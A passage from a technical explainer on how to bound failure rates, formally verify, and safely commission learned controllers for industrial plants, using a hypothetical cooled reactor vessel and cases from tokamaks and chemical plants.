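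The speed depends on the simulator. At the pace of Argonne's detailed nuclear plant code, 30 plant-years would take some 1,700 years.

Fast simulation makes it easy to run enough trials, so the main problem is the simulator's accuracy. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their paper and agreed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt was now about the equipment that runs the tests and the program that judges the results. For the vessel, a program that only checks whether the temperature reached the trip's limit would pass a shift that ended with the vessel cold and full of unreacted feed.

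Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh millions of clean runs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it omits some effect, and that with this effect the policy would cause a dangerous build-up of feed once in ten years. The expected rate is then at least

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

which is 20 times the limit for overcooling. More runs in the same simulator cannot reduce this figure. The 1% is not an especially gloomy assumption: Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

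### Sampling rare failures more often

Engineers can also reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, the weighting method described earlier. It is most useful when failures are rare but their likely causes are known.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that its baseline controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. With ordinary sampling, an evaluator needs about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure, and about 280,000 to see the 100 or so failures that bring the standard error down to a tenth of the estimated failure rate.

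In the earlier example, a warm spell in the cooling water affects 1 shift in 10,000, and the policy fails in 80% of those shifts. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million shifts to find 100 failures. If half the runs include a warm spell, 250 runs are enough, and after weighting, the standard error is about 8% of the estimated failure rate.

That precision applies only to the cause the owner already knew about. Suppose a sticking valve also leads to a demand in 1 shift in 10,000. The 125 runs under ordinary conditions have about a 1% chance of including one, so the estimate will almost certainly look precise and stable while missing a problem that more than doubles the true rate. If one does turn up, it has a weight of 2 and adds 2/250, or 0.008, to an estimate of 0.00008, raising it about a hundredfold.

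Including some runs from ordinary conditions at least prevents worse jumps in the estimate. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one because it caps the weight of any run. With half the runs drawn from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 2.

Long runs are especially awkward without such a ceiling. If the program changes the odds of the disturbance in every minute of a shift, the weight of the run is the product of 480 ratios. If every ratio were 1.05, the weight would be about 15 billion, and a handful of runs would determine the whole estimate.

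Sampling can also focus on the conditions that a mathematical proof doesn't cover. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* expresses the total failure probability as w × p_R, where w is the probability of the unproven region and p_R is the probability of failure within it. If the owner could prove that 99% of shifts are safe, an overall failure limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow a limit of 1 in 100 for the remaining shifts. About 300 failure-free samples from those shifts would support that limit, compared with 30,000 if the samples came from all conditions.

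### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The 30-year figure is calculated without anything the owner knew before the policy ran the vessel. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible demand rate and updating those probabilities as results come in. But few assessors can honestly supply a complete set of starting probabilities, and optimistic ones could make the estimated demand rate too low.

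Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), requires only that the assessor state a few probabilities that the evidence supports. The method then takes the least favourable result across every set of starting beliefs consistent with those probabilities.

Suppose the simulations and design reviews leave an assessor 90% sure that the policy causes at most 0.01 demands a year, a tenth of the limit, and unable to say anything more. The least favourable belief puts the 90% at exactly 0.01 and the other 10% just above 0.1. After T trouble-free years, the confidence that the policy meets the limit is at least

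0.9e^(−0.01T) / (0.9e^(−0.01T) + 0.1e^(−0.1T))

This reaches 95% after 8.3 years. The earlier evidence replaces more than 20 years of running, so the assessor needs very good reasons for the 90%.

It also matters what the assessor is 90% sure of. If the assessor is sure only that the rate is no more than 0.1, the least favourable belief puts all the probability just below or just above 0.1. A clean record is then equally likely in both cases, so the confidence stays at 90% however long the vessel runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise find that testing is futile unless the assessor starts with enough confidence. They drop the assumption that tests are independent, and favourable results can then eventually lower the confidence of an assessor who started with too little. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few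 failures gives more confidence than a perfect one.

Under this approach, even one failure greatly increases the running time required. If the assessor above also accepts that the rate is at least 0.001 a year, a single demand raises the requirement from 8.3 years to 54. Without that minimum, one demand would invalidate the claim, because the assessor's 90% confidence could rest entirely on the policy being perfect, which the demand would disprove. Salako and Zhao likewise report that each additional failure calls for significantly more testing.

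Salako and Muhammad's own question is slightly different: how likely is the system to get through its next m uses after k successful ones? With the same 90% belief and one trouble-free year, the chance of a second is at least the smallest value of

(0.9e^(−0.02) + 0.1e^(−2x)) / (0.9e^(−0.01) + 0.1e^(−x))

over all rates x above 0.01. That value is 96%, at a rate of about 0.73 demands a year. A much higher rate would probably have shown itself in the first year, and a much lower one would do less harm in the second. Before any running the guaranteed chance was 89%, while Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge would say 50% after the first year.

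This approach has been applied mainly to autonomous vehicles and nuclear protection software, and there too it works best for moderate claims. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that it can give enough confidence when requirements are not too extreme, but that extreme requirements would still need very strong evidence from other sources.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log gives only the number of failures, not their types, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can make a dangerously optimistic claim. The vessel's log should therefore distinguish ordinary overheating from a runaway that follows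 overcooling.

### Can anyone quantify an AI's failure probability?

The formula for clean trials does not depend on what is inside the controller, so it works as well for a neural network as for a conventional program. If a frozen controller ran for 30 trouble-free plant-years under stable conditions, the owner would have a sound upper bound on how often its policy causes demands. The view of CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC that nobody can yet quantify an AI component's failure probability is therefore too strong for a frozen controller, if taken literally.

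The regulators' position is stronger if it concerns what anyone can know before operation. Engineers can often calculate the reliability of a relay or pump from data on many similar parts, but they can't calculate a policy's demand rate from its network's weights. Testing gives a rate only for the policy with a particular plant and mix of conditions, and before start-up that plant is a simulator.

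Other engineers take a middle view of software in general. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever having set a universal numerical limit on what testers can show, because that depends on the system and the evidence.

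Even a weak bound helps decide how reliable the rest of the plant has to be. After one trouble-free year, the vessel's owner can claim only that the trip will face no more than 3 demands a year. To keep accidents below one in 10,000 years on that evidence alone, the owner would need a trip that fails at most once in 30,000 demands, which is 30 times as reliable as the current one.

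## Using plant records and mathematical proof

Off-policy evaluation and formal verification can both assess a new policy without letting it move the valve. Off-policy evaluation uses the vessel's logs, which record how the real plant responded over years under a PID loop, to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Formal verification uses the frozen network and a model of the plant to try to prove that a stated limit holds for every starting condition in a given range.

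### Reweighting old shifts

Let μ(u|x) be the probability that the old controller chose valve setting u when the measurements were x, and let π(u|x) be the same probability for the new policy. The importance-sampling estimate from n recorded shifts is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(uₜ|xₜ) / μ(uₜ|xₜ)

Rᵢ is the score of shift i. If the score is 1 for a shift with a demand and 0 otherwise, V̂ estimates the chance of a demand per shift.

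Engineers can use similar weights to correct for simulating rare disturbances more often than they occur, but here the ratio is between probabilities of the controller's actions. The probability of everything that happens in a shift is the product of the probabilities of the controller's choices and of the plant's responses. The plant responds to a given action in the same way no matter who or what chose it, so the plant's terms cancel in the ratio, and engineers can compute the estimate without a model of the plant.

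Importance sampling needs the old controller to have sometimes taken the new policy's actions. A PID loop is deterministic, so it always outputs the same setting for the same readings and accumulated error. If it set 40% where the new policy would set 42%, the ratio is zero, and the entire shift gets zero weight. Ten years of such logs would give an estimate of zero demands for almost any new policy, even a dangerous one.

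The owner could make future logs usable by adding small random movements to the PID output and recording the probability of each one. Operators who set valves by hand already vary their actions, but engineers then have to estimate the probabilities. Operators may also act on information that isn't in the logs. If an operator opens the valve further after a phone call about a warm batch of feed, the logs will make it look as if wide openings cause high temperatures.

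Long shifts cause a further problem. Suppose the old controller picks the new policy's setting about 99% of the time. The ratio is then about 1.01 when they agree and zero when they don't, and its mean square is 1.01. The effective sample size, the number of shifts under the new policy that would be equally informative, is roughly

n / 1.01⁴⁸⁰ ≈ n / 119

In this example, that is the number of shifts in which the two controllers agreed on all 480 decisions. A year has 1,095 shifts, of which about nine would be such shifts. If none of the nine had a demand, the owner could claim with 95% confidence only that the chance of a demand is below 28% per shift. For whole days, the divisor is 1.01¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 1.7 million, so the owner would need about 4,600 years of records to find one usable day.

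Engineers can reduce the loss of effective sample size by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that moment. This helps with a measure such as coolant use, where each minute counts separately. Over one hour, the effective sample then shrinks by less than half. The method helps much less with a runaway that follows hours of overcooling.

### Models, combined estimates and bounds

A model-based estimate avoids the ratios. Engineers fit a model to the logs and run the new policy in it, so they don't need the old controller's probabilities. But the model has to be right about actions that the logs may not contain. When those actions are missing, two very different models can fit the logs equally well, as in the earlier example of a controller that always set u = 5x.

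A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. It works backwards from the end of a shift with

Vₜ = V̂(xₜ) + ρₜ ( rₜ₊₁ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ, uₜ) )

where ρₜ is the probability ratio at step t. V̂ is the model's prediction of the rewards still to come under the new policy, and Q̂ is the same prediction if the next action is the recorded one. The term in brackets measures the model's error. If the model is usually 15 points too optimistic about the new policy's actions, the correction removes about 15 points.

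The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right, as long as the old controller sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. With ordinary PID logs, the ratio is usually zero from the first decision, so the formula returns the model's prediction.

High-confidence bounds add a margin for chance. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, states that with probability 1 − δ the true value is at most

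V̂ + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where b is the largest possible weighted score. In the example above, b is 119. With a year of shifts and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.4, which is useless for a probability that cannot exceed 1. The bound also assumes that the shifts are independent, that the recorded probabilities are correct and that the plant has not changed. Other bounds can be tighter, but none can supply the missing shifts.

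Off-policy evaluation is therefore more useful for comparing the vessel's coolant use or temperature error over short periods than for estimating how often its trip will activate.

### A fusion controller trained on old records

Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, used 18 years of records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and each run, called a shot, is extremely expensive. Their controller sets the power and torque of eight beams that inject particles into the plasma. It aims to bring the plasma's normalised pressure and the difference in rotation between two plasma layers to target values.

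The team fitted neural-network models to 15,534 shots. On the most recent 10% of shots, predictions 0.1 seconds ahead explained 46% of the variance in pressure and 33% on average across all outputs. The models were overconfident. The team trained the policy on many versions of the models so that it would depend less on any one of them.

The team compared training methods by running the resulting policies in separate evaluation models, which were also trained on the most recent shots. This is a harder test than reusing the training models, but the two sets of models had the same design and shared most of their data, so they could make the same errors. The team then trained the final candidates on the evaluation models, so when it picked the best one, only the historical shots used as starting points were new to that policy.

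The paper describes three shots on the real machine. In one, the team used the models to choose fixed power and torque settings in advance. The pressure came very close to its target, but the rotation difference fell short. In another, the policy adjusted the power itself and followed a series of rising pressure targets. It overshot the last one slightly and began to oscillate before a plasma disruption ended control. In the third, the policy tracked its rotation targets poorly.

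After the pressure test, Char and colleagues found a bug that, when beam use was high, made the beam power change by more than the policy had commanded. They think it may explain the oscillation. When they replayed the shot in the models that could reach the highest target, the policy neither overshot nor oscillated. The bug was in the new set-up, so no estimate from old records would have included it. Such an estimate would also leave out a scaling error between the vessel's network and its valve.

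The team had no time to test the existing controllers for comparison, but expected them to track pressure more reliably. The experiment shows that records alone can produce a controller that partly works on a difficult machine. Three shots are far too few to show that the evaluation method can predict failures.

### Following a whole range of temperatures

A simulation follows one starting temperature at a time, whereas reachability analysis calculates all the states the plant could reach under the controller from a whole set of starting states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating these states exactly is generally intractable for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If this larger set stays below the trip's limit, the modelled plant does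 too. If it crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive, because the states above the limit may come only from the approximation.

The simple model of the vessel shows how this works:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ − 0.05uₜ

Suppose the network computes u = 5x and the temperature starts anywhere from 2 kelvin below target to 2 kelvin above it.

1. Passing this range through the network gives extra valve openings between −10 and 10 points.
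2. In the plant model, 1.05x lies between −2.1 and 2.1, and 0.05u lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. Combining the extremes gives a new range of −2.6 to 2.6 kelvin.

The true range is only −1.6 to 1.6, because every deviation shrinks by 20%. The calculation let x and u vary separately, so it included cases where the vessel is hot and the valve is nearly closed. Repeated to cover ten minutes of operation, it gives a range of about ±28 kelvin, while the true range is about ±0.2.

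Splitting the starting range solves the problem. If x is between 1 and 2, then u is between 5 and 10, and the next deviation is between 0.55 and 1.85. If x is between 0 and 1, the next deviation is between −0.25 and 1.05. The negative half is a mirror image, so all four pieces together give −1.85 to 1.85. This lies inside the original range, so the same argument applies at every later minute, and a deviation that starts within 2 kelvin stays within 2 kelvin. Real tools use tighter approximations, but many also split the starting set, sometimes into hundreds of pieces.

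### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Engineers can also prove a claim about all future steps without following the plant through them. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. For the vessel, V(x) = x² works, since

V(xₜ₊₁) = (0.8xₜ)² = 0.64 V(xₜ)

The deviation must therefore shrink towards zero. If disturbances can change the temperature by up to 0.2 kelvin a minute in either direction, the next deviation is at most 0.8|x| + 0.2, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 1. The temperature then settles to within about 1 kelvin of the target. The proof only works with a firm limit on the disturbance, not just an estimate of its typical size.

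A barrier certificate proves only that the plant never enters an unsafe region. It is a function B that is zero or negative in every permitted starting state and positive in every unsafe state. The proof has to show that B can never become positive once it is zero or negative. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct actions during operation, but here the certificate is only a proof.

Suppose the trip acts at deviations above 10 kelvin and the valve can open by at most 20 extra points. The policy then sets u = 5x up to 4 kelvin and u = 20 above that. Take B(x) = x − 10. From 4 to 10 kelvin,

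xₜ₊₁ ≤ 1.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 + 0.2 = 9.7

If the current deviation is below 4 kelvin, the next is at most 3.4 kelvin. The modelled vessel can therefore never cause a demand if its deviation starts at or below 10 kelvin.

If fouling reduces the valve's effect from 0.05 to 0.02 kelvin per point, the same calculation gives 10.3, and the proof fails. The proof holds for any value between 0.035 and 0.05, so one proof covers a loss of up to 30% of the valve's effect. The vessel's operating envelope includes fouling of up to 15%. But a proof is subject to the simulator gap, just as a simulation is. This model has only one variable and cannot represent a build-up of unreacted feed, so the proof does not cover a runaway after overcooling.

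For larger systems, programs search for these functions. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a second network to mark out a set of states that the plant can never leave. A verifier looks for counterexamples, the program trains the second network on any it finds, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that the plant cannot leave the set. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), which deals with Lyapunov functions, reports that small counterexamples can remain after such training, so its verifier shrinks the region covered by the claim to exclude them. An owner should check that the final region still includes the conditions in which the plant will run.

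### What current tools can prove

A well-known early test case was ACAS Xu, an unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its networks are small and their task is easy to state, so researchers could try to prove that a network never gives a certain kind of bad advice over a range of aircraft positions. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

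Proofs of this kind cover only the network, but whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and how the pilot responds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests the whole loop. One of its problems uses networks from a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. With a moderate pilot response, the tool CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart for two of four starting climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the worst permitted response, only one starting rate passed.

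Four tools took part in this year's competition, which had 12 problems. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drone with 12 state variables | 50 | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 30 | CORA took 412 seconds and CROWN-Reach 135 seconds; JuliaReach could not prove it |
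| The same robot, with a controller trained to be robust | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 500 | CORA proved it in 227 seconds for a reduced set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |

The networks in this competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The docking controller came from reinforcement learning and has two layers of 256 neurons, like Durkin and colleagues' policy. Sasaki and colleagues describe the plant and controller as relatively simple, and attribute the difficulty to the docking problem's nonlinear safety limit. The length of a run also matters, because approximation errors can build up over the many steps of the pole problem, and one of the vessel's shifts has nearly as many decisions.

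The competition used the same 12 problems in 2025, and the tools that returned this year proved essentially the same ones as they did then. Some became faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Training can make a controller easier to verify, as the two robot results show, but the benefit varies. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) found that the methods they tried improved a small drone's controller but were "limited in scope and usefulness".

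The proof must also match the installed controller's timing and arithmetic. Three of the tools proved that a controller brings a single pendulum into a safe range on time when it acts at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation. Rounding can also matter near a limit. Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline counterexample may count as valid or invalid depending on how software computes the network. If the trip acts at 10 kelvin, the vessel's owner could allow for rounding by proving that the deviation stays below 9.5 kelvin.

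Aviation regulators are interested in such proofs but have not decided how to use them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes formal analysis of neural networks as one of the methods under study for meeting EASA's objectives.

### When the weights change

An off-policy estimate applies to one policy, but engineers can reuse the same records after retraining by calculating new ratios. They should set some records aside for the final estimate to avoid selection bias.

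A proof generally has to be redone after the controller is retrained. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) retrains a controller, reruns the reachability analysis, and repeats both steps until the controller passes for 50 time steps.

Reusing parts of the old proof can speed up verification when a network's weights change. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on top of verifiers that split a problem into cases. IVAN saves the tree of cases from the original proof, removes splits that helped little, and starts from the smaller tree to verify the updated network. In a small worked example, this takes three bound calculations, compared with nine from scratch. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu.

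IVAN still checks every case for the new weights, so the new proof does not rely on the networks being similar. However, the published results are for networks without a plant in the loop. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from reusing earlier results, but only for related questions about the same network. That would help an owner who wants to check many limits on one frozen policy.

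If engineers know in advance how far the weights may move, they can sometimes prove a whole range of policies safe at once. Suppose the vessel's policy is u = kx, with no limit on the valve and no disturbance. Then

xₜ₊₁ = (1.05 − 0.05k) xₜ

For any k from 2 to 10, the number in brackets lies between 0.55 and 0.95, so every deviation shrinks. A learning program could change k within this range at any time without invalidating the proof.

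*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) applies this idea to larger networks. The method calculates how much the weights can change before an earlier result stops applying, and runs a new check when they change by more. Together with other shortcuts, this made verification up to 100 times faster. Lechner and colleagues also include the plant in their proof, which shows safety over unlimited time for every set of weights in a box around the original ones. After each update, a program can move any weight outside the box back to its edge.

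*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) also keeps updates inside a certified box. It doesn't need a full model of the plant, but engineers must label which actions are unsafe in each state. The method then proves that every policy in the box avoids those actions. Such labelling is feasible in the small grid worlds used to test the method. The vessel's policy has nine inputs, so it would need labels for a very large number of states, or a proof that covers whole regions of them.

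The guarantee in *SafeAdapt* also applies only to the original task, but the usual reason for learning is that something has changed. The policy u = 2x from the earlier fouling example has a gain inside the proven range, yet it lets the temperature run away once the jacket is fouled.

Engineers can guard against this by covering the range of policies and the range of plant conditions in the same proof. For k between 2 and 10 and a valve effect between 0.035 and 0.05, the number in brackets stays between 0.55 and 0.98. Such a proof is easy with one adjustable number. In a network with 70,000 weights, the uncertainty grows from layer to layer, and the largest range of weights that a tool can certify may be too small for the policy to learn anything useful.

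## Bringing the controller onto the plant in stages

The vessel's owner now has a frozen policy that has passed its simulations, but it has never acted on the real vessel. Commissioning, the work of bringing new equipment into service, can supply that missing evidence in stages. The policy gains influence only as the evidence builds up, so early mistakes stay small. For the vessel, the stages might look like this:

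| Stage | New evidence | What would stop it | Who has the valve after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware test with a simulated vessel | Timing, wiring and scaling of signals | A late, missing or wrong output | Nobody has to take over, because the real valve is not connected |
| Shadow mode | How the policy reacts to real measurements | Proposals or measurements outside the expected range | The PID loop, which had it all along |
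| Advice to operators | How the vessel responds to settings that operators accept | Frequent rejections, or temperatures that differ from the predictions | The operator, who switches back to PID |
| Control within narrow limits | How the vessel responds to the policy's own decisions | Too large a deviation, or a policy that keeps pushing against its limits | The PID loop, automatically |
| Wider authority | Larger valve movements and more operating conditions | The same events, or any demand on the trip | The PID loop; after a trip, the feed also stays off |

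### Testing the control computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the plant's control computer to a simulator that runs in real time. The computer receives simulated instrument signals and sends back valve commands. The test can reveal mistakes outside the network, such as a command for 40% that reaches the valve as 4%. The fusion controller trained on old records had a similar fault in the link between its commands and the beam power, which the team found only after a live run. Engineers can also unplug a thermometer or restart the computer mid-shift and check that control passes to the PID loop.

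A controller has less time to compute each action on a faster machine. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that controls the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second. The network has at most 50 microseconds, half of each control cycle, to compute its output. The team kept the network small, removed the parts needed only for training, and ran an automated timing test on every policy before using it.

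### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the PID loop controls the valve. Engineers learn how the policy responds to real noise, missing readings and sensor drift, and how often the vessel leaves the operating envelope. They can also feed the PID loop's actual valve settings into the simulator and compare its predictions with the measured temperatures.

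Shadow mode cannot show how the vessel would have responded to the policy's actions, because none of those actions reached the valve. The measurements the policy receives all result from the PID loop's decisions.

In the earlier example of a badly fouled vessel, each extra point of valve opening lowers the temperature by only 0.02 kelvin a minute. Suppose a simplified PID loop sets u = 5x and the policy would set u = 2x. With the PID loop in charge,

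xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ − 0.02 × 5xₜ = 0.95xₜ

and every deviation shrinks. At 0.2 kelvin above target, the PID loop opens the valve by one extra point and the policy proposes 0.4. The difference looks trivial, and a reviewer might even credit the policy with saving coolant. With the policy in charge, deviations grow by 1% a minute, as calculated earlier, so the same 0.2 kelvin reaches 10 kelvin, where the trip acts, in about six and a half hours. Shadow mode could run for years without revealing this, because the PID loop corrects each deviation before the policy's weaker response can matter.

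Shadow mode can also make a good policy look bad. If the policy's thermometer reads 0.1 kelvin higher than the PID loop's, a policy that uses accumulated error will add up 144 kelvin-minutes of error in a day and propose an ever wider opening. In control, it would have corrected the error within minutes. Engineers have to reset this total before the policy takes over, or the valve will jump. If the policy sets u = kx + mS, where S is the accumulated error, they can choose

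S = (u_now − kx) / m

so that its first command equals the valve's present setting.

The PID loop still controls the plant in shadow mode, so a year without a demand is evidence about that loop and does not count toward the policy's trouble-free years, which start only when the policy takes control.

### Advice to operators

In the next stage, operators see the policy's proposals and decide whether to use them, so the plant responds to some of the policy's choices for the first time. Before the 35-day test on the distillation column, Yokogawa (2022) and the plant's owner checked the policy against past operating data, including how it would have acted during earlier problems. They then used live data to check stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions.

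While operators can reject the controller's proposals, the results depend on their judgement as well as the policy. If they reject the worst 2% of proposals, nobody sees what those would have done on the plant. The owner should record every rejection and run those cases in the simulator.

Advice also suits slow processes better than the vessel, where an operator would have to enter 480 settings a shift. Entering them less often changes how the controller behaves. Suppose the policy sets u = 5x in a clean vessel and the operator enters its proposal every n minutes. At the end of that time the deviation is

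1.05ⁿx − (1.05ⁿ − 1) × 5x

With an entry every five minutes, a deviation of 1 kelvin above target becomes 0.1 kelvin below, which is fine. With an entry every 15 minutes, it becomes 3.3 kelvin below and then 11 kelvin above, so a policy that works well at one decision a minute would look dangerous at that interval. For the vessel, a few shifts with an entry every five minutes would be enough before moving to the next stage.

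### Control within narrow limits

The policy can then set the valve itself, but only within, say, two points of the PID loop's setting. In the fouled vessel, the policy that sets u = 2x wants less cooling than the PID loop. Once the deviation passes about 0.7 kelvin, the limit stops it from going further, and

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ − 0.02 × (5xₜ − 2) = 0.95xₜ + 0.04

The temperature settles 0.8 kelvin from target. A flaw that would have caused a demand on the safety system under full control now causes a small offset, and the policy stays at its limit. A real PID loop's integral term might remove the offset and hide the problem, so engineers should record both the temperature and how often the policy reaches its limit.

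Limits can themselves cause failures if the policy did not train with them. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a policy on the DIII-D tokamak that adjusts the total beam power and the plasma's shape. The policy had to keep the pressure high while avoiding tearing, a magnetic field instability that often ends in a disruption, or sudden loss of the plasma. The team had also set a minimum beam power for a different reason, but had not included it in the training. In one run, the policy commanded less power as an instability approached, but the power was already at the minimum, and the plasma disrupted. The vessel's owner should therefore repeat the simulations with the commissioning limits in place.

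The controller that takes over must also be able to recover the vessel from the state it receives. Suppose that it opens the valve fully, adding 20 points of cooling, that each point lowers the temperature by b kelvin a minute, and that disturbances add up to 0.2 kelvin a minute. The temperature is then certain to fall only if

x < (20b − 0.2) / 0.05

In a clean vessel, where b is 0.05, this gives 16 kelvin, so the fallback can recover from any deviation below the trip's limit. If fouling has lowered b to 0.02, it gives only 4 kelvin. Handing control back to the fallback at 3 kelvin would therefore work in both vessels, but 5 kelvin would be too late in the fouled one.

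Handing a cold vessel back to a PID loop is harder. If the policy has overcooled the vessel for an hour, the loop responds to the low temperature by closing the cooling valve, which warms a vessel full of unreacted feed. Stopping the policy because the vessel is too cold should therefore also shut off the feed, and engineers need a separate procedure for using up the feed that has accumulated.

A trial in two commercial buildings is a good model for the handover. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) left the buildings' existing controller in charge by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. The existing controller took back control automatically if the learned one broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company involved could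 also turn off the learned controller, and an operator then had to flip the switch again to restart it.

### Wider authority

Engineers can give the policy more authority by extending its range, its running time or the conditions it handles, or by removing backup controls. They should change one of these at a time so that they can tell what caused any new problem.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, describe such a sequence. Their controller could take over in the middle of a run, so they could test it at the end of other scientists' runs without affecting the main experiments. In the first test, they left on a separate fast controller for the plasma's vertical position. In the next run, they let the learned controller operate for 3 seconds instead of 0.5 and switched off the fast controller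 partway through. Vertical control did not get worse, but the plasma's outer edge had moved much closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the reference run used for training, and the controller was producing 15% less total coil current.

The first live session revealed a weakness that the training had missed. To correct it, the team changed how the training simulated the plasma's temperature and pressure, and brought new controllers to a second session. These kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre. Each controller ran as trained in the simulator, without further tuning.

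Commissioning is too short to confirm that the vessel meets its limit of 0.1 demands a year. Thirty-five days without a demand support an upper bound of only about 31 a year. This stage is better used to test the simulator, which provides most of the evidence about rare events. Before each shift's results come in, the simulator can predict a range that should contain the shift's highest temperature 95% of the time. In a month of 90 shifts, four or five should fall outside their predicted range. If 12 do, chance is unlikely to be the cause, and the owner should stop widening the policy's authority until engineers understand the discrepancy.

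### The distillation column and the gas plant

ENEOS Materials now owns the distillation column, but it belonged to JSR at the time of the test. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Yokogawa developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa tried it on a set of water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated plant in April 2020, before the project with JSR began that August. The project took 18 months, including the 35 days of live control from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

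According to Yokogawa, the policy kept the liquid level under control, all the product met specification, and people had to do little more than monitor it. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained active, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. For the longer test, Yokogawa reports stable control through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and a 40% cut in steam use. That cut is compared with operators setting the valves by hand, so it doesn't show that FKDPP would beat a good automatic controller.

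The policy was probably frozen while it ran the plant, since Yokogawa describes learning only in a simulator, but the company never says so outright. The academic who praises the results in both announcements works at the institute that helped develop the algorithm, so his comments are not an independent check.

In Yokogawa's later account, the plant's staff say that during the 35 days several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The manager does not suggest that anything was wrong, but an operator who feels the need to ask permission may act too late in a real emergency. The vessel's operators should have clear authority to return to the PID loop without asking.

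At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP controllers run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers used a simulator to test how the trained controllers responded to disturbances, then introduced the controllers one subsection at a time and left the interlocks intact. Preliminary results show that steam and amine use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. Amine is the chemical that absorbs the gases. These are company figures, and the article gives no test period or method of comparison.

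It is harder to tell whether the Fadhili controllers are frozen. According to the article, they can adapt to situations not included in training, but a frozen controller can also appear to adapt, so a buyer would need a written answer from the supplier.

### Fusion experiments

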